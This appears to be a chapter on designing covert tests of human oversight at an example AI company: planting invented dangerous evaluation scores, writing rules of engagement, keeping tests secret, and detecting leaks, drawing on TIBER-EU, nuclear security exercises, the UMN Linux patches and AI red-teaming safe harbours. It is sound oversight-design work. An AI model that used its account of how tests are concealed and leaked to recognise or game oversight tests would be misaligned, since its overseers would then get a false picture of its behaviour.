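For the example company, the security department is a poor choice because it helps run the release process being tested. Internal audit could sensibly lead the work, with an outside firm designing and carrying out the deception. Internal audit knows where the records are, and the outside firm's staff do not have to keep working alongside the people they have deceived. Both should report to the commissioning body, so that no executive can edit the results before that body sees them.

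Hiring outside testers does not help if they already work for the people being tested. Since 1982, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has judged security at nuclear plants partly through "force-on-force" exercises, in which mock attackers try to reach and damage the equipment that protects the nuclear fuel while the plant's guards try to stop them. Until 2001, the attackers were police officers or guards from the same or other plants. Pilot exercises after the September 2001 attacks showed that these teams did not always perform as well as a credible adversary would.

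The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) describes how the regulator chose a replacement attack force. A force of its own would have required 40 full-time employees and could not have been ready by the October 2004 deadline. In December 2003 the commissioners voted to have the industry select and train the attackers. Industry representatives had been reluctant to accept a single permanent team because they feared it would become more skilful than the attackers that plants were required to withstand. Their trade association then gave the work to Wackenhut, which already supplied the guards at about half of the country's nuclear plants.

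Wackenhut now had a commercial reason to want its attackers to lose at the plants it guarded, and perhaps to win at the others. GAO questioned the attackers' independence in 2004 testimony to Congress, according to *Wackenhut's Nuclear Security Contract Questioned by Members of Congress, GAO*, a union press release on SecurityInfoWatch. The NRC replied in a letter to one critic that it had directed its staff to ensure a clear separation of functions within the company.

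The inspector general examined that separation in 2006. He concluded that Wackenhut and the trade association had taken reasonable steps, but that nobody could guarantee complete separation or be certain that the two sides of the company had not exchanged details of the exercises. The safeguards were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. The NRC had also sent six months of exercise dates to the trade association, which had no use for them and forwarded them to Wackenhut.

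He found no actual leak, and he thought that the NRC's inspectors had adequate ways to spot a rigged exercise. The case is therefore evidence of a conflict that the regulator could not rule out, rather than of cheating. The conflict was also partly avoidable, because the Department of Energy had offered in June 2003 to provide a mock attack force, probably through a Wackenhut subsidiary that guarded no nuclear power plants. NRC staff left this offer out of the options they gave the commissioners, although the inspector general considered it viable.

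### How European banks divide the roles

The ECB's TIBER-EU framework (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red teaming) separates the people who manage a test from those who carry it out and those who certify it. The tests are covert attacks on the live systems of banks and other financial firms, normally repeated about every three years. National authorities decide whether to adopt the framework. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some firms to undergo such tests, and the ECB wrote the 2025 edition of TIBER-EU so that a firm that follows it can also satisfy DORA.

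The tested firm remains responsible for the test and its risks. Its board appoints a control team lead to manage the test, and the lead assembles as small a team as possible. The control team works independently of both the testers and the "blue team", meaning all the staff and contractors who do not know about the test. The authority, which may be a central bank or a financial supervisor, appoints a test manager from its own staff. The test manager must approve the test's scope and the control team's membership, but does not run the test or answer for its outcome. If the test manager and the lead cannot agree on a crucial decision, each can take it to superiors in their own institution.

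The test manager enforces the rules mainly through the attestation, a signed statement that the test met them. The manager can refuse to sign if someone has compromised the test's secrecy or quality, or if there are strong signs of foul play. The firm may still finish the exercise for its own benefit, but authorities in other countries will not recognise it. The ECB strongly encourages authorities not to have their testing staff supervise the same firm. This separation should make the firm somewhat more willing to let the testing staff see its failures.

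Leading the control team takes a lot of time. The ECB's weekly estimates for the four phases add up to about 410 to 950 hours over 60 weeks or slightly more, with up to 30 hours a week during the attack. A board that asks someone to do this on top of her normal work should expect either the test or the normal work to suffer.

The firm must buy its threat intelligence, the research behind the attack scenarios, from outside. It may use its own employees as testers only in exceptional circumstances and with the test manager's prior approval. The test manager must refuse if the firm used internal testers for its previous two tests. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm, or for a technology provider in the same group, for the preceding 12 months. None of them may belong to the team that responds to incidents. Banks that DORA classes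 as significant may not use internal testers at all. The ECB worries that employees already know what the firm can detect and may be less open about what they find. Even where it allows internal testers, the ECB recommends adding an experienced outsider to manage the red team.

TIBER-EU tests people and processes as well as technology, but not the most senior managers. The board should approve the scope and hears about the test's progress. The control team usually includes an executive, such as the chief operating officer, who can make decisions when the team's lead needs them. The control team also intervenes if an alarm would do unacceptable damage to the business or bring in outsiders such as the police. These arrangements are prudent when testers are attacking a live payment system, but they make the test poor evidence of how the executive at the top would respond to a warning, because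 that executive knows the firm hired the attackers. The test can still show whether an analyst's warning is passed up through the firm.

An oversight test therefore needs a stricter rule about who may know. Nobody who sits on the control team or receives progress reports can also be a subject. At the example company, the claim about dangerous results concerns the safety officer and every member of the board's risk committee, so none of them can authorise the test. The chair of the audit committee could authorise it if she does not also sit on the risk committee and the board has already given her the power to order tests without consulting the other directors. Without that power, she would have to ask the full board for permission at a meeting where half of the subjects might be present.

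### When the board or chief executive is the subject

If only the chief executive is being tested, the board can authorise the test, but the chief executive must not control its budget or receive its papers. If the board itself is being tested, nobody inside the company is well placed to commission the test or receive its results.

A regulator is the strongest candidate where it has the legal power. The directors cannot dismiss it, and it can demand records that they would prefer to withhold. But the NRC, which had the power to inspect nuclear plants, lacked the staff to stage a mock attack on one, so it handed that task back to the industry. A regulator would also need help from inside the company to imitate a vice-president who pressures an engineer, for example. And if the same officials can fine the company for what they find, directors will consult their lawyers before answering questions.

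Another option is an independent trustee, perhaps a retired judge, who holds the money and the contract with the testers. The company pays in advance, so the chief executive cannot end the test by refusing to pay an invoice. However, the trustee has only the rights the contract gives him. If the company cancels his building pass, he can sue, or publish what he knows if the contract allows it, but he can't enter the building to read the committee's minutes. It also matters who chooses him, because an executive willing to pick a pliable safety officer would also pick a pliable trustee.

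The board could instead agree in advance, before anyone has a particular result to hide, to one test of senior management within the next 18 months, and let someone else choose the date and scenario. The directors would know that a test was coming and might behave better for a while, but few people can stay on their guard for 18 months. The bigger problem is that a board can usually cancel what it has agreed. The mandate should therefore require the board to give written reasons for any cancellation, and the trustee to send them to the regulator or the main shareholders. The board could still stop the test, but outsiders would know that it had done so.

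For the example company, the best choice is probably an advance mandate held by a trustee, unless a regulator has the power and the staff to do the job. The trustee needs a mandate to enforce, and a mandate without a trustee relies too heavily on the directors' goodwill, much as the nuclear safeguards relied on Wackenhut's. Together they make interference harder to hide, but they would not stop a chief executive who was prepared to falsify records and break contracts.

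The trustee also needs the directors' trust and a way to reach them within hours. A director who believes an invented danger is real may properly tell a regulator, a partner or the company's investors, and the trustee must be able to tell the directors the truth before that happens.

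## Writing the rules of engagement

The rules of engagement set out in writing what the testers may do, whom they may test, when the test ends, and what conditions require them to stop. The rules matter most to the people being tested, who can't object to a test they don't know about. The testers and the control team should draft the rules together, and the commissioning body should sign them before anyone plants a score. Covert tests of European banks follow a similar document, the red team test plan. Under the ECB's framework, both the bank's control team and the authority's test manager must approve the plan and every later change to it.

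### The flawed Linux patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false identities to send developers of the Linux operating system patches, or proposed changes to the code, that looked helpful but contained deliberate flaws. The researchers called these patches "hypocrite commits". The timeline quoted by Cook (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, includes a patch from an address beginning "jameslouisebond".

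The dispute began in April 2021, after developers received another batch of poor patches from the university. A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) thought the new patches were honest work, but so bad that nobody could tell them from sabotage. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the stable version of the Linux kernel, banned the whole university from contributing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. The Linux Foundation's advisory board then organised a review of the university's earlier contributions. Another commenter on LWN said the board's report thanked 85 developers for their help.

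The Linux review board found that none of the researchers' buggy code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. But the project wasted developers' time and damaged their trust in contributors. One reviewer had tried to mentor the supposed newcomer. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) apologised for the extra work caused by the "inappropriately designed" project.

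A clause requiring consent from someone with authority over the project would probably have prevented most of this. A senior maintainer who knew of the test could have limited the number of patches and stepped in before a colleague began teaching a fictional beginner. The confusion in April called for a separate clause on evidence logs. If that maintainer had held a complete list of the test patches and the accounts behind them, the developers would have had less reason to suspect everything else from the university. In its May apology, the University of Minnesota still had to point out that the board's findings omitted one address, which a visiting student on the team had used to send four patches.

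### Scope, dates and permitted lies

A narrow scope limits the damage a test can do, but it may exclude the route that a real concern would take. The ECB handles this by limiting the testers' targets to systems behind a bank's critical functions, while letting them enter through any part of its IT infrastructure. The example company could similarly restrict where the testers place an invented score, but let staff send it anywhere inside the company.

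Choosing the dates involves a similar compromise, because a long test is less conspicuous than a short one but leaves people believing false things for longer. The ECB requires at least 12 weeks of active testing. The example company needs about as long, because each of its ten seeded reports has a 30-day deadline and the two versions of each concern go out weeks apart. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) calls for a detailed timeline, partly so that the control team can spot clashes with events such as the quarterly accounts. Any scores the example company plants in the last week before a launch should belong to a model other than the one being launched, so that an engineer who responds correctly does not delay a real release.

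The rules should also ensure that the test ends on time. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs the tests that DORA requires of some financial firms, makes testers responsible for "scope and date kill switches" on their tools. An invented score could likewise have an expiry date, after which the system withdraws it even if the testers forget to.

The rules should permit only the lies that the claim under test requires. To test the sign-off rule, the cooperating manager has to say that the safety officer has agreed by telephone, but he does not have to say that she is in hospital. The ECB requires the test plan to state ethical limits on social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), but lets the testers and the bank decide most of them.

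A sensible limit is that testers may lie about work but not about things that affect people's private lives. Suppose the example company wants to know whether staff report suspicious emails, and a tester suggests a message promising a holiday bonus. An employee who is short of money might spend the bonus before learning that it does not exist. A criminal might well send that message, and it would probably fool more people than a fake parcel notice, but the company can test whether staff report suspicious emails without it. The rules should also forbid messages that claim a legal power or imply a legal deadline, because a worried recipient might pay a lawyer to answer one. The control team should exclude anyone who is on sick leave or facing disciplinary action.

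### Forbidden acts and personal data

The European Commission forbids testers to destroy equipment without authority, alter information in an uncontrolled way, deliberately interrupt critical functions, attack systems outside the scope, or disclose results without permission. The ECB also wants testers' contracts to ban blackmail and any threats or bribes to employees. A real adversary might use these tactics, so banning them limits what a bank can learn from the test, such as whether a clerk would take a bribe.

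The gap is larger in an oversight test, which often studies how junior staff respond to pressure. An executive who wants a result buried might remind an engineer that her contract is up for renewal. In the example company's test, the manager is allowed to tell the engineer that a partner is waiting, but not to mention her pay, appraisal or job. If she refuses him, the company learns that its staff can resist mild pressure. The findings should call the pressure mild, so that the board does not assume she would also have resisted a threat.

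The testers will also see personal information when they search mailboxes. Copying whole mailboxes would make events easier to reconstruct but would expose years of private messages. The testers should search only for the planted item's reference number and for messages that discuss it, and the control team should approve any wider search.

The ECB has the testers delete a bank's sensitive material from their own equipment after they finish the final reports. That protects the staff, but it could destroy evidence that someone needs to dispute a finding. The example company could have its testers delete their copies and leave one encrypted set with an outside lawyer until the deadline for disputing findings has passed.

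The rules also have to cover real wrongdoing that testers find by accident. If testers searching for an invented score find a real one that someone has hidden, they should report it to the commissioning body the same day. If they waited until the final report, they would be helping to hide it.

### Contacts, stop conditions and real emergencies

The testers need a leader, a deputy and a secure way to reach the control team immediately. The ECB also asks for contact details for every tester and a progress meeting at least once a week, preferably every day. It asks everyone to use a code name for the bank, in case a message leaks.

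The control team has to hear about an alarm before anyone does something irreversible in response. For banks, the ECB suggests placing trusted contacts at the top of the escalation chain for security incidents. This won't work for the example company, because the people at the top are among those it is testing. It should place its contacts where a decision leaves the company or becomes hard to reverse. Contacts could include the lawyer who sends notices to regulators and the operations manager who can shut down a service, provided neither is being tested.

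Some stop conditions should be automatic. Under the ECB's guidance, the control team's leader should pause the test if defenders start to shut down critical servers, report an incident to the supervisor or file a police report, and then deal with the matter while revealing as little as possible. The example company should also stop the test for an imminent dismissal or resignation, serious distress, or any real business decision that depends on an invented fact. The control team needs discretion to stop the test for anything the drafters did not foresee, and should record its reasons. Automatic conditions protect staff from a control team that is too reluctant to stop the test, but they can also end a test just as it becomes informative.

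If an employee is about to report an invented danger to a regulator, the control team should tell her that it was invented, as the trustee would tell a director, and must not order her to keep quiet. If she has already reported it, the team should itself contact the regulator at once, confirm that the danger was invented and say that she acted in good faith. Warning one official at the regulator in advance would make this easier, but it would add another person who could reveal the test.

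A real emergency may also happen during the test. The ECB therefore has testers tell the control team, before they start where possible, which internet domains, email addresses and other infrastructure they will use, so that the team can tell a real attack from the simulated one. For an oversight test, the equivalent is a complete list of planted items. If an alarming score is not on the list, the control team must treat it as real. If a serious incident begins, the testers should stop and withdraw every invented item, even those that seem unrelated, because the staff handling the incident need accurate records and no distractions. Nobody outside the control team should be allowed to dismiss an alarm on the assumption that it is part of the test.

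### Leg-ups and suspensions

Testers sometimes get stuck because the institution defends itself well or they run out of time. In TIBER-EU tests, the control team can then give them a "leg-up", such as a login to an internal network. The European Commission defines a leg-up as help or information that lets testers continue along an attack path when they can't advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative. The test plan lists the leg-ups testers are likely to need, with the person responsible and a deadline for each. Both the control team and the test manager must approve a leg-up.

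The ECB argues that leg-ups, the help given to testers, make up for time and methods the testers lack, since real attackers may have months to prepare and no ethical limits. *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a field guide from the security company mnemonic, recommends giving the smallest possible leg-up and documenting it rigorously.

Suppose a planted score at the example company has gone unread for 72 hours, so the company has missed both deadlines. The testers still want to know what the safety officer would do with it. The control team could ask an engineer to look at that day's results, or send the score to the officer directly. Asking the engineer helps less, because she still has to recognise the problem and pass it on. Sending the score to the officer tests only his response.

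The test report must record the leg-up, or its readers will draw the wrong conclusion. In a bank, the testers play the attacker, so leaving out a leg-up would make the defences look weaker than they were. With planted scores, the control team helps the warning get through, so leaving out the leg-up would make the reporting look stronger than it was. If the report said only that the risk committee received the score, the board would not know that the score had been lost until somebody intervened. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires testers to list every leg-up and every deviation from the plan. The example company's report should also state the step at which the testers needed help and judge the earlier steps as failed.

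To suspend a test, a member of the control team gives the testers a code word agreed in advance. The testers then stop creating new events and tell the control team which invented items are still in circulation. The control team withdraws any that could do harm, then decides whether to resume, change the plan or end the test. In TIBER-EU, the control team's leader consults the test manager before suspending a test, for instance when a real intrusion is discovered. In an oversight test, the control team should suspend first and consult afterwards, because a false notice might be minutes from being sent outside the institution.

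A suspension can weaken the test's results. If it begins 20 hours after the testers plant a score, nobody knows whether the officer would have received that score by the 24th hour, so the testers should void it. If they void three of the 12 scores and cannot replace them, the chance of seeing at least one loss falls from 93% to about 87%, on the earlier assumption that one dangerous result in five gets lost. Staff may also become suspicious if an alarming result suddenly disappears, which makes any later success less convincing. The report should therefore state when and why each suspension happened, who ordered it and which events it affected.

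If a bank's staff discover a test and it can't continue in secret, the ECB allows the testers and defenders to work together as a last resort. The European Commission describes one such method, called "catch-and-release", in which the defenders catch the testers and then let them carry on. The example company could similarly ask a team that had recognised an invented score to explain what it would have done next. The answer might show that the procedure is confused, but it would be no better evidence than a tabletop exercise.

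### Logs, debriefing and punishment

The testers need to write one log before the test and keep another during it. The first lists every invented score, request and report, with its reference number, its location and the date by which the testers must remove it. An outside lawyer should hold a sealed copy so that nobody can later add a success or remove a failure. The testers record each action in the second log as they take it. The ECB asks testers to explain in advance how they will log all their actions and protect the log afterwards. A detailed log helps settle disputes about who did what, but it also contains the names of people who made mistakes, so few people should have access to it.

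Staff should also have a chance to correct the testers' version of events. In TIBER-EU, the leader of the control team tells the defenders about the test once the active phase is over. The testers deliver their report within four weeks of the end of testing, and the defenders deliver theirs within ten. The two sides then go through the events together. If an engineer at the example company ignored a score, the testers' log would show only that she had ignored it. In the review, she might explain that she did so because a faulty sensor had produced three similar scores that week.

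An oversight test shouldn't leave anyone wondering for ten weeks whether she is in trouble. The control team should speak privately to everyone directly affected within two working days of the end of the test, and before their managers hear the results. Speaking to each person straight after her own event would be kinder, but she might warn colleagues whose events are still to come. The control team should accept that risk if she is distressed or about to make a decision she can't undo.

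The rules should forbid managers from punishing anyone for failing a test event. An engineer who releases a dummy model because her manager told her to has revealed a weakness in the institution's oversight, and punishing her would teach her colleagues to hide the next mistake. The ban has to cover appraisals, pay and promotion as well as formal discipline, and the easiest way to enforce it is to keep names out of the results managers receive. The ban should also protect the manager who cooperates in the test and any employee who stops or reports him.

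A board may object that such a ban would shelter real misconduct. If an employee deletes an invented score because he believes it is real and wants to hide it, treating this as only a failed test seems too lenient. The rules could let the commissioning body refer deliberate concealment or retaliation to an ordinary investigation, in which investigators would have to hear the employee's account and find out whether he acted under orders. Staff should know about this exception before any test, and it should be too narrow to cover carelessness.

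### What deception does to trust

Deceiving staff can damage the oversight and reporting that the test is meant to improve. A case handler who has received one invented complaint may handle the next real one less carefully. An employee thinking of reporting her boss may wonder whether the company will mistake her report for a test. Even staff who receive no false messages may resent working for an employer that sends them.

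The usual reply is that an institution can keep the deception small, tell staff in general terms that it runs such tests, and explain each test soon after it ends. A reader made a similar argument in LWN's discussion of the Linux affair, in which the developers had not agreed to any such test. He thought the outrage was exaggerated, because his employer regularly sent staff fake phishing emails and he found them merely annoying. Another reader replied that somebody senior would have authorised those emails, and that employees had probably accepted such tests in their terms of employment.

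This distinction explains why an employer may do some things that a stranger may not, but it overstates how freely employees consent. Someone who needs a job can hardly refuse a clause about covert tests, and may not remember it five years later. Contractors and members of the public may never have seen it. Another commenter cited the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of US research ethics, under which consent generally includes the opportunity to withdraw at any time, but people can't withdraw from a test they don't know about.

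General notice that tests may occur is also of limited use. Staff learn little from a vague notice, and a specific one will put them on their guard. Notice may also make them doubt real alarms. Debriefing corrects the false belief the test created, but a person who felt humiliated may feel no better for hearing that the test followed the rules.

One of the researchers who had complained about the Linux study described a stricter standard for academic work. He wrote on LWN that researchers may proceed without informed consent only in very limited cases, where asking for it would defeat a purpose of overriding public interest, and only with close oversight by an independent committee. He also counted wasted time as a harm. A company could borrow the idea of independent review by having someone outside management, perhaps with a staff representative who will not be a subject, review the proposed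 lies and ask whether an honest test would answer the same question.

The LWN discussion doesn't include measurements of how much covert tests reduce trust, and the effect probably depends on how staff already regard their employer. The example company could at least compare how many real reports its hotline receives in the six months before and after the test. A sharp fall would suggest that trust had suffered, although a small company may receive too few reports for a useful comparison. Covert tests seem justified for claims that matter to safety and that the company can't check from its records, but they are hard to justify as a routine way of keeping staff alert.

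### Rules for the example company

The company's rules could fit on one page:

1. The test runs for 14 weeks. Every invented item expires on the last day, and the testers confirm that it has gone.
2. An outside lawyer holds a sealed log of all 12 scores, eight requests and ten reports. The testers may add an item only with the control team's written approval, and must send the lawyer a dated copy.
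3. The testers may lie about work, but not about anyone's pay, job, health or family. Nobody may threaten or bribe an employee.
4. No invented result may delay a real launch, and no dummy release may contain a working model.
5. No false notice may go to a real authority. If one does, the control team corrects it immediately.
6. The control team intercepts before any irreversible step, such as a dismissal, a public statement or the shutdown of a service, and tells the people involved as much of the truth as they need.
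7. Any member of the control team can stop the test. If a real emergency begins, all testing stops.
8. The report lists every leg-up, suspension, voided event and change to these rules.
9. Everyone directly affected hears the truth in private within two working days of the end of the test, and nobody suffers for having failed.

The fifth and sixth rules prevent the company from fully testing the last step of oversight, which is informing people outside the company. It can check whether the lawyer receives a correct draft notice, but not whether she sends it. A board that wants to know more would have to arrange a joint exercise with the regulator.

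### Safe harbours for outside testers

An outside researcher who examines an AI model uninvited has no signed rules like these. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. In informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, Longpre and colleagues also found that fear of such reprisals gave researchers a reason to choose milder subjects. This finding rests on testimony from people with a stake in the matter rather than a survey, though they were well placed to know.

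"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies voluntarily offer researchers two protections. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they followed the company's policy on disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a suspended account can prevent them from testing even if the company has promised not to sue.

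To make the technical protection work without sheltering people who misuse the model, Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted universities or non-profits decide which researchers qualify. Alternatively, a company could suspend accounts as before but give researchers a transparent way to appeal. Advance approval by a university would take the choice away from the company, which might favour researchers who share its views, but it could leave out people without academic connections. Anyone could appeal a suspension, but they would lose access in the meantime, and the company might still be reviewing its own decision.

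The US Department of Justice offers narrower protection. Its 2022 guidelines, as Longpre and colleagues quote them, say that "good-faith security research should not be charged". They define this research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. A researcher looking for racial bias in a model might fall outside that definition, so the proposal extends it to other kinds of unwanted behaviour. A federal guideline also would not stop a company from suing, or a county from prosecuting, as Dallas County did in the Iowa courthouse case.

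These protections all cover people who probe computer systems, and would do little for an outsider who tested a company's oversight by inventing a complaint. He would be deceiving employees rather than examining the company's model, and if they believed him, no control team would be ready to intervene. Employees would still need protection from his mistakes even if a safe harbour protected him from the company.

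## Keeping the test secret from those being tested

If an engineer at the example company read the rules of engagement, she would know that 12 invented scores were coming and would probably check the evaluation system every morning for 14 weeks. All 12 might then reach the safety officer on time. The company would learn that its staff can pass on a dangerous score when they expect one, but not whether they would do so in an ordinary week.

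People work differently under inspection, even when they already have strong reasons to work well. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, sends inspectors on unannounced, week-long visits every 18 to 36 months. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined whether fewer patients died during those weeks. It covered admissions under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, and compared inspection weeks with the three weeks before and the three weeks after. Hospitals could not choose the inspection date, so the comparison is close to a randomised experiment.

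Among about 245,000 admissions in inspection weeks, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% among nearly 1.5 million admissions in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 0.12 percentage points lower in inspection weeks (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or roughly one death fewer per 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, it was 0.38 points lower (0.03 to 0.74). Barnett and colleagues also found that mortality returned to its earlier level when the inspection weeks ended.

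The study does not show what staff did differently. Rates of one common hospital infection, deaths after cardiac arrest and two patient safety measures did not change significantly. The research association AcademyHealth notes that the study is observational, covers only Medicare patients, and may have detected such a small effect only because the database was huge. The study also compares staff who knew inspectors were in the building with staff who knew they were not, which is a smaller advantage than knowing what a test will contain. But doctors and nurses want their patients to live whether or not inspectors are present, so being watched could well make more difference to a chore that people neglect, such as reading a hotline mailbox.

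### When to announce a test

An announced test shows what people can do at their best, so a failure is strong evidence of a problem. If the example company tells its hotline staff that a test report will arrive on Monday, and nobody has answered the report 30 days later, the company doesn't need to deceive anyone with a covert test. The company learns much less from a pass, and can follow up with a covert test some months later, when staff have stopped expecting one.

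Safety can also rule out a complete surprise. A mock attack on a site with armed guards could get someone killed if the guards mistook it for a real one. Covert testers from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency responsible for airport screening, notify a few people at the airport immediately before they start, to protect the testers.

Announced exercises are also better for training, because people can stop, ask questions and try again. If the example company wants new deployment staff to practise refusing an unsigned release, it should tell them that they are practising. Live exercises can also be expensive. Officials at the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee put the cost of one at $50,000 to $85,000, and planners there first simulated attacks on a computer and then staged only some of them.

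### The airport tip-off of 2006

On 24 April 2006, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security began covert tests of access controls at 14 airports. His testers went to Charleston, then Savannah, and then Jacksonville on 27 and 28 April. By then, people in airline and airport security were warning one another by email.

According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009), TSA staff then sent the warning, at 2:51 p.m. on 28 April, to about 388 users of NetHub, an internal network linking headquarters with more than 400 airports. Recipients learned that the testers carried fake identity cards and altered the dates on boarding passes. They also learned that the testers included a couple and that the woman's identity card showed a person of another race. A senior TSA official recalled the message within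 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had received it. Four of them worked at three of the airports still to be tested.

Several senior officials knew of the email, including TSA's liaison to the testing team, but none told the inspector general. He therefore had no chance to change his methods or testers for the remaining 11 airports. He did not open his investigation until November 2007, more than a year after the tests were due to end.

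TSA replied that airport police had spread the word first, that the tests concerned airports rather than TSA, and that the duty officer had feared people were posing as federal employees. The last point deserves some sympathy, since a security network should pass on warnings about strangers with forged papers. But the inspector general noted that nobody had alerted the FBI, the air marshals or TSA's own intelligence section, as they surely would have if they had believed the threat was real. He concluded that TSA knew the tests were authorised. However, he was judging a leak of his own test. He also gave no comparison of results before and after the email, so its effect on them is unknown.

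The leak appears to have begun with people who spotted the testers at work, because the warning named the wrong government department as the one running the tests. Telling fewer people about the tests would not have prevented that. Using different testers and a different trick at each airport might have limited the damage.

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) found that, between August 2003 and May 2004, the airport's control room staff followed covert testers on surveillance cameras and on foot, then told screeners when one was approaching. Managers from TSA and the screening contractor directed them to do this. The investigation followed a screener's letter, written six months after managers had ordered the practice to stop.

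### Two leaks at Y-12

On 26 June 2003, guards at Y-12 defended the site against four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would lose two decisively, but they won all four. The site's manager became suspicious and started an inquiry, which the Energy Department's inspector general then took over.

According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two guards who took part in the test had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others. But the inspectors watched the simulations and saw that certain early events would reveal which attack was under way. They judged the test results tainted and unreliable.

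Current and former guards also told the inspectors that managers had been passing on details of tests since the mid-1980s, such as which building and wall the attackers would target. Some described blocking the sensors that register a simulated gunshot. The inspectors found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support or refute it. The two employees whom witnesses named denied leaking anything. They said their employer, Wackenhut, trained its guards on the site's weakest points, which the tests also targeted, so ordinary training could look like a tip-off. Wackenhut had helped to plan the tests that its own guards took, and it later supplied mock attackers for commercial nuclear plants.

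A similar conflict led to another leak nine years later. After a break-in at Y-12 in July 2012, federal inspectors prepared a written test of the guards' knowledge. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes how the test reached the guards. The inspectors sent it, encrypted, to "trusted agents" to check for accuracy. The federal security official at the site thought commenting was not his job, so the site's operating contractor forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. By the next day, an officer there was circulating the questions and answers to shift captains as a study aid. An inspector found a copy in a patrol car at about 11 p.m. on 29 August, the night before the test.

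The guards' supervisors said they had not noticed the heading that marked the document as a test. The inspector general did not believe them, but the covering email had contained no instruction to keep the contents secret. The inspectors rewrote the test and afterwards began using email that recipients had to acknowledge and could not forward. In at least one case, they went over the questions in person instead.

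### Millennium Challenge 2002

Even when nobody leaks a test, the people running it can spoil the result by restricting the adversary until the defender wins. This happened in Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million war game that Congress required. The US Joint Forces Command ran it in July and August to try out new ways of fighting. A blue team played the US military of 2007, and a red team under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps general, played an enemy in the Gulf. Beforehand, General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, called the game "free play" and said the red team could win, according to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015).

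The organisers were good at keeping secrets from the red team. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper describes filters that removed the blue force's true positions from his team's computers. He hid his plans even from the ambassador who played his country's leader. Then he struck first, with missiles and speedboats full of explosives. By Zenko's count, the attack sank 19 ships in perhaps ten minutes.

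The controllers refloated the ships. Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to practise a forced landing and were available for only 36 hours. Later, the controllers forbade the red team to fire on blue transport aircraft, made it place its air defences in the open and refused to let it use chemical weapons. On 29 July, the exercise director began sending orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, and Van Riper gave up command. A week later, when the blue team lacked the strength to take four islands, the controllers told the red team to script a surrender on two of them.

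Kernan defended the war game as "first and foremost" an experiment, as quoted in the blog post *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006). This is a good reason for refloating the fleet, since the command couldn't otherwise have held the landing for which it had borrowed the troops. Zenko also cautions that most accounts rely on Van Riper, who distrusted the new ideas from the start and set out to expose their weaknesses. But officials later claimed that the game had validated every major concept. The command conceded in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that controllers constrained the red team until "the end state was scripted". A scripted landing can train the people who carry it out, but it can't show that the landing would succeed against an enemy who resists.

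The controllers could have recorded the red team's victory as the result of the test and run the rest as a drill. Van Riper's report is a useful model for reporting restrictions honestly. He lists each one, gives the controllers' reason where he knows it, and rates how much it weakens the conclusions. If the example company's control team stops the manager from claiming that the safety officer has agreed by telephone, its report should state that the remaining requests were easier to resist.

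### Keeping the secret at the example company

The company should first list everyone who has to know about the test, with a reason beside each name. The list includes the control team, the testers, the cooperating manager and the outside lawyer. Somebody also has to check that the invented scores look real. At Y-12 the company under test was given that task. The example company should instead choose someone with no stake in the result, perhaps an engineer who left last year. She may still have friends there, so she should see only the scores, not the dates.

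People on the list should read the plan in person, or on a system that logs each reader and blocks forwarding. The first page should state what the document is, whom they may discuss it with and whom to call if it gets out. It should include a promise that nobody will be penalized for promptly admitting a mistake. TSA's officials might have called the inspector general sooner if they had expected to be thanked for it.

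If staff know that the company runs covert tests, the possible dates should span a year or more. Within the 14 weeks of testing, each item has to appear when a real one plausibly might. An engineer would doubt a score that appeared on a Sunday when no evaluation was running, or one saved from an account she had never seen. The testers should vary the model, the type of danger and the wording between the four evaluation teams, so that a team that recognises one score as a test can't tell the others what to look for.

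To trace a leak, the control team's leader can put a different false detail in each person's copy of the plan. One copy might list an extra hotline report about the Lisbon office and another a report about the Oslo office, although the company has no office in either city. If staff start asking about Oslo, the leader knows which copy to investigate. The detail must concern something that cannot exist, or a member of the control team might dismiss a real alarm because it matched the false entry in her copy. Two people who compare copies will notice the difference, and the leader can't trace a leak that mentions only the dates. Even when the leader identifies the copy, its owner may not be the leaker, since an assistant may have read it.

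### Signs of a leak in the results

The Y-12 manager became suspicious because he had a forecast to compare with the result. The example company should write one down before it begins, using its past records where it can, and look for these patterns afterwards:

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Results much better than forecast | All 12 scores arrive, although one real result in five has gone astray in the past | Luck, or recent training |
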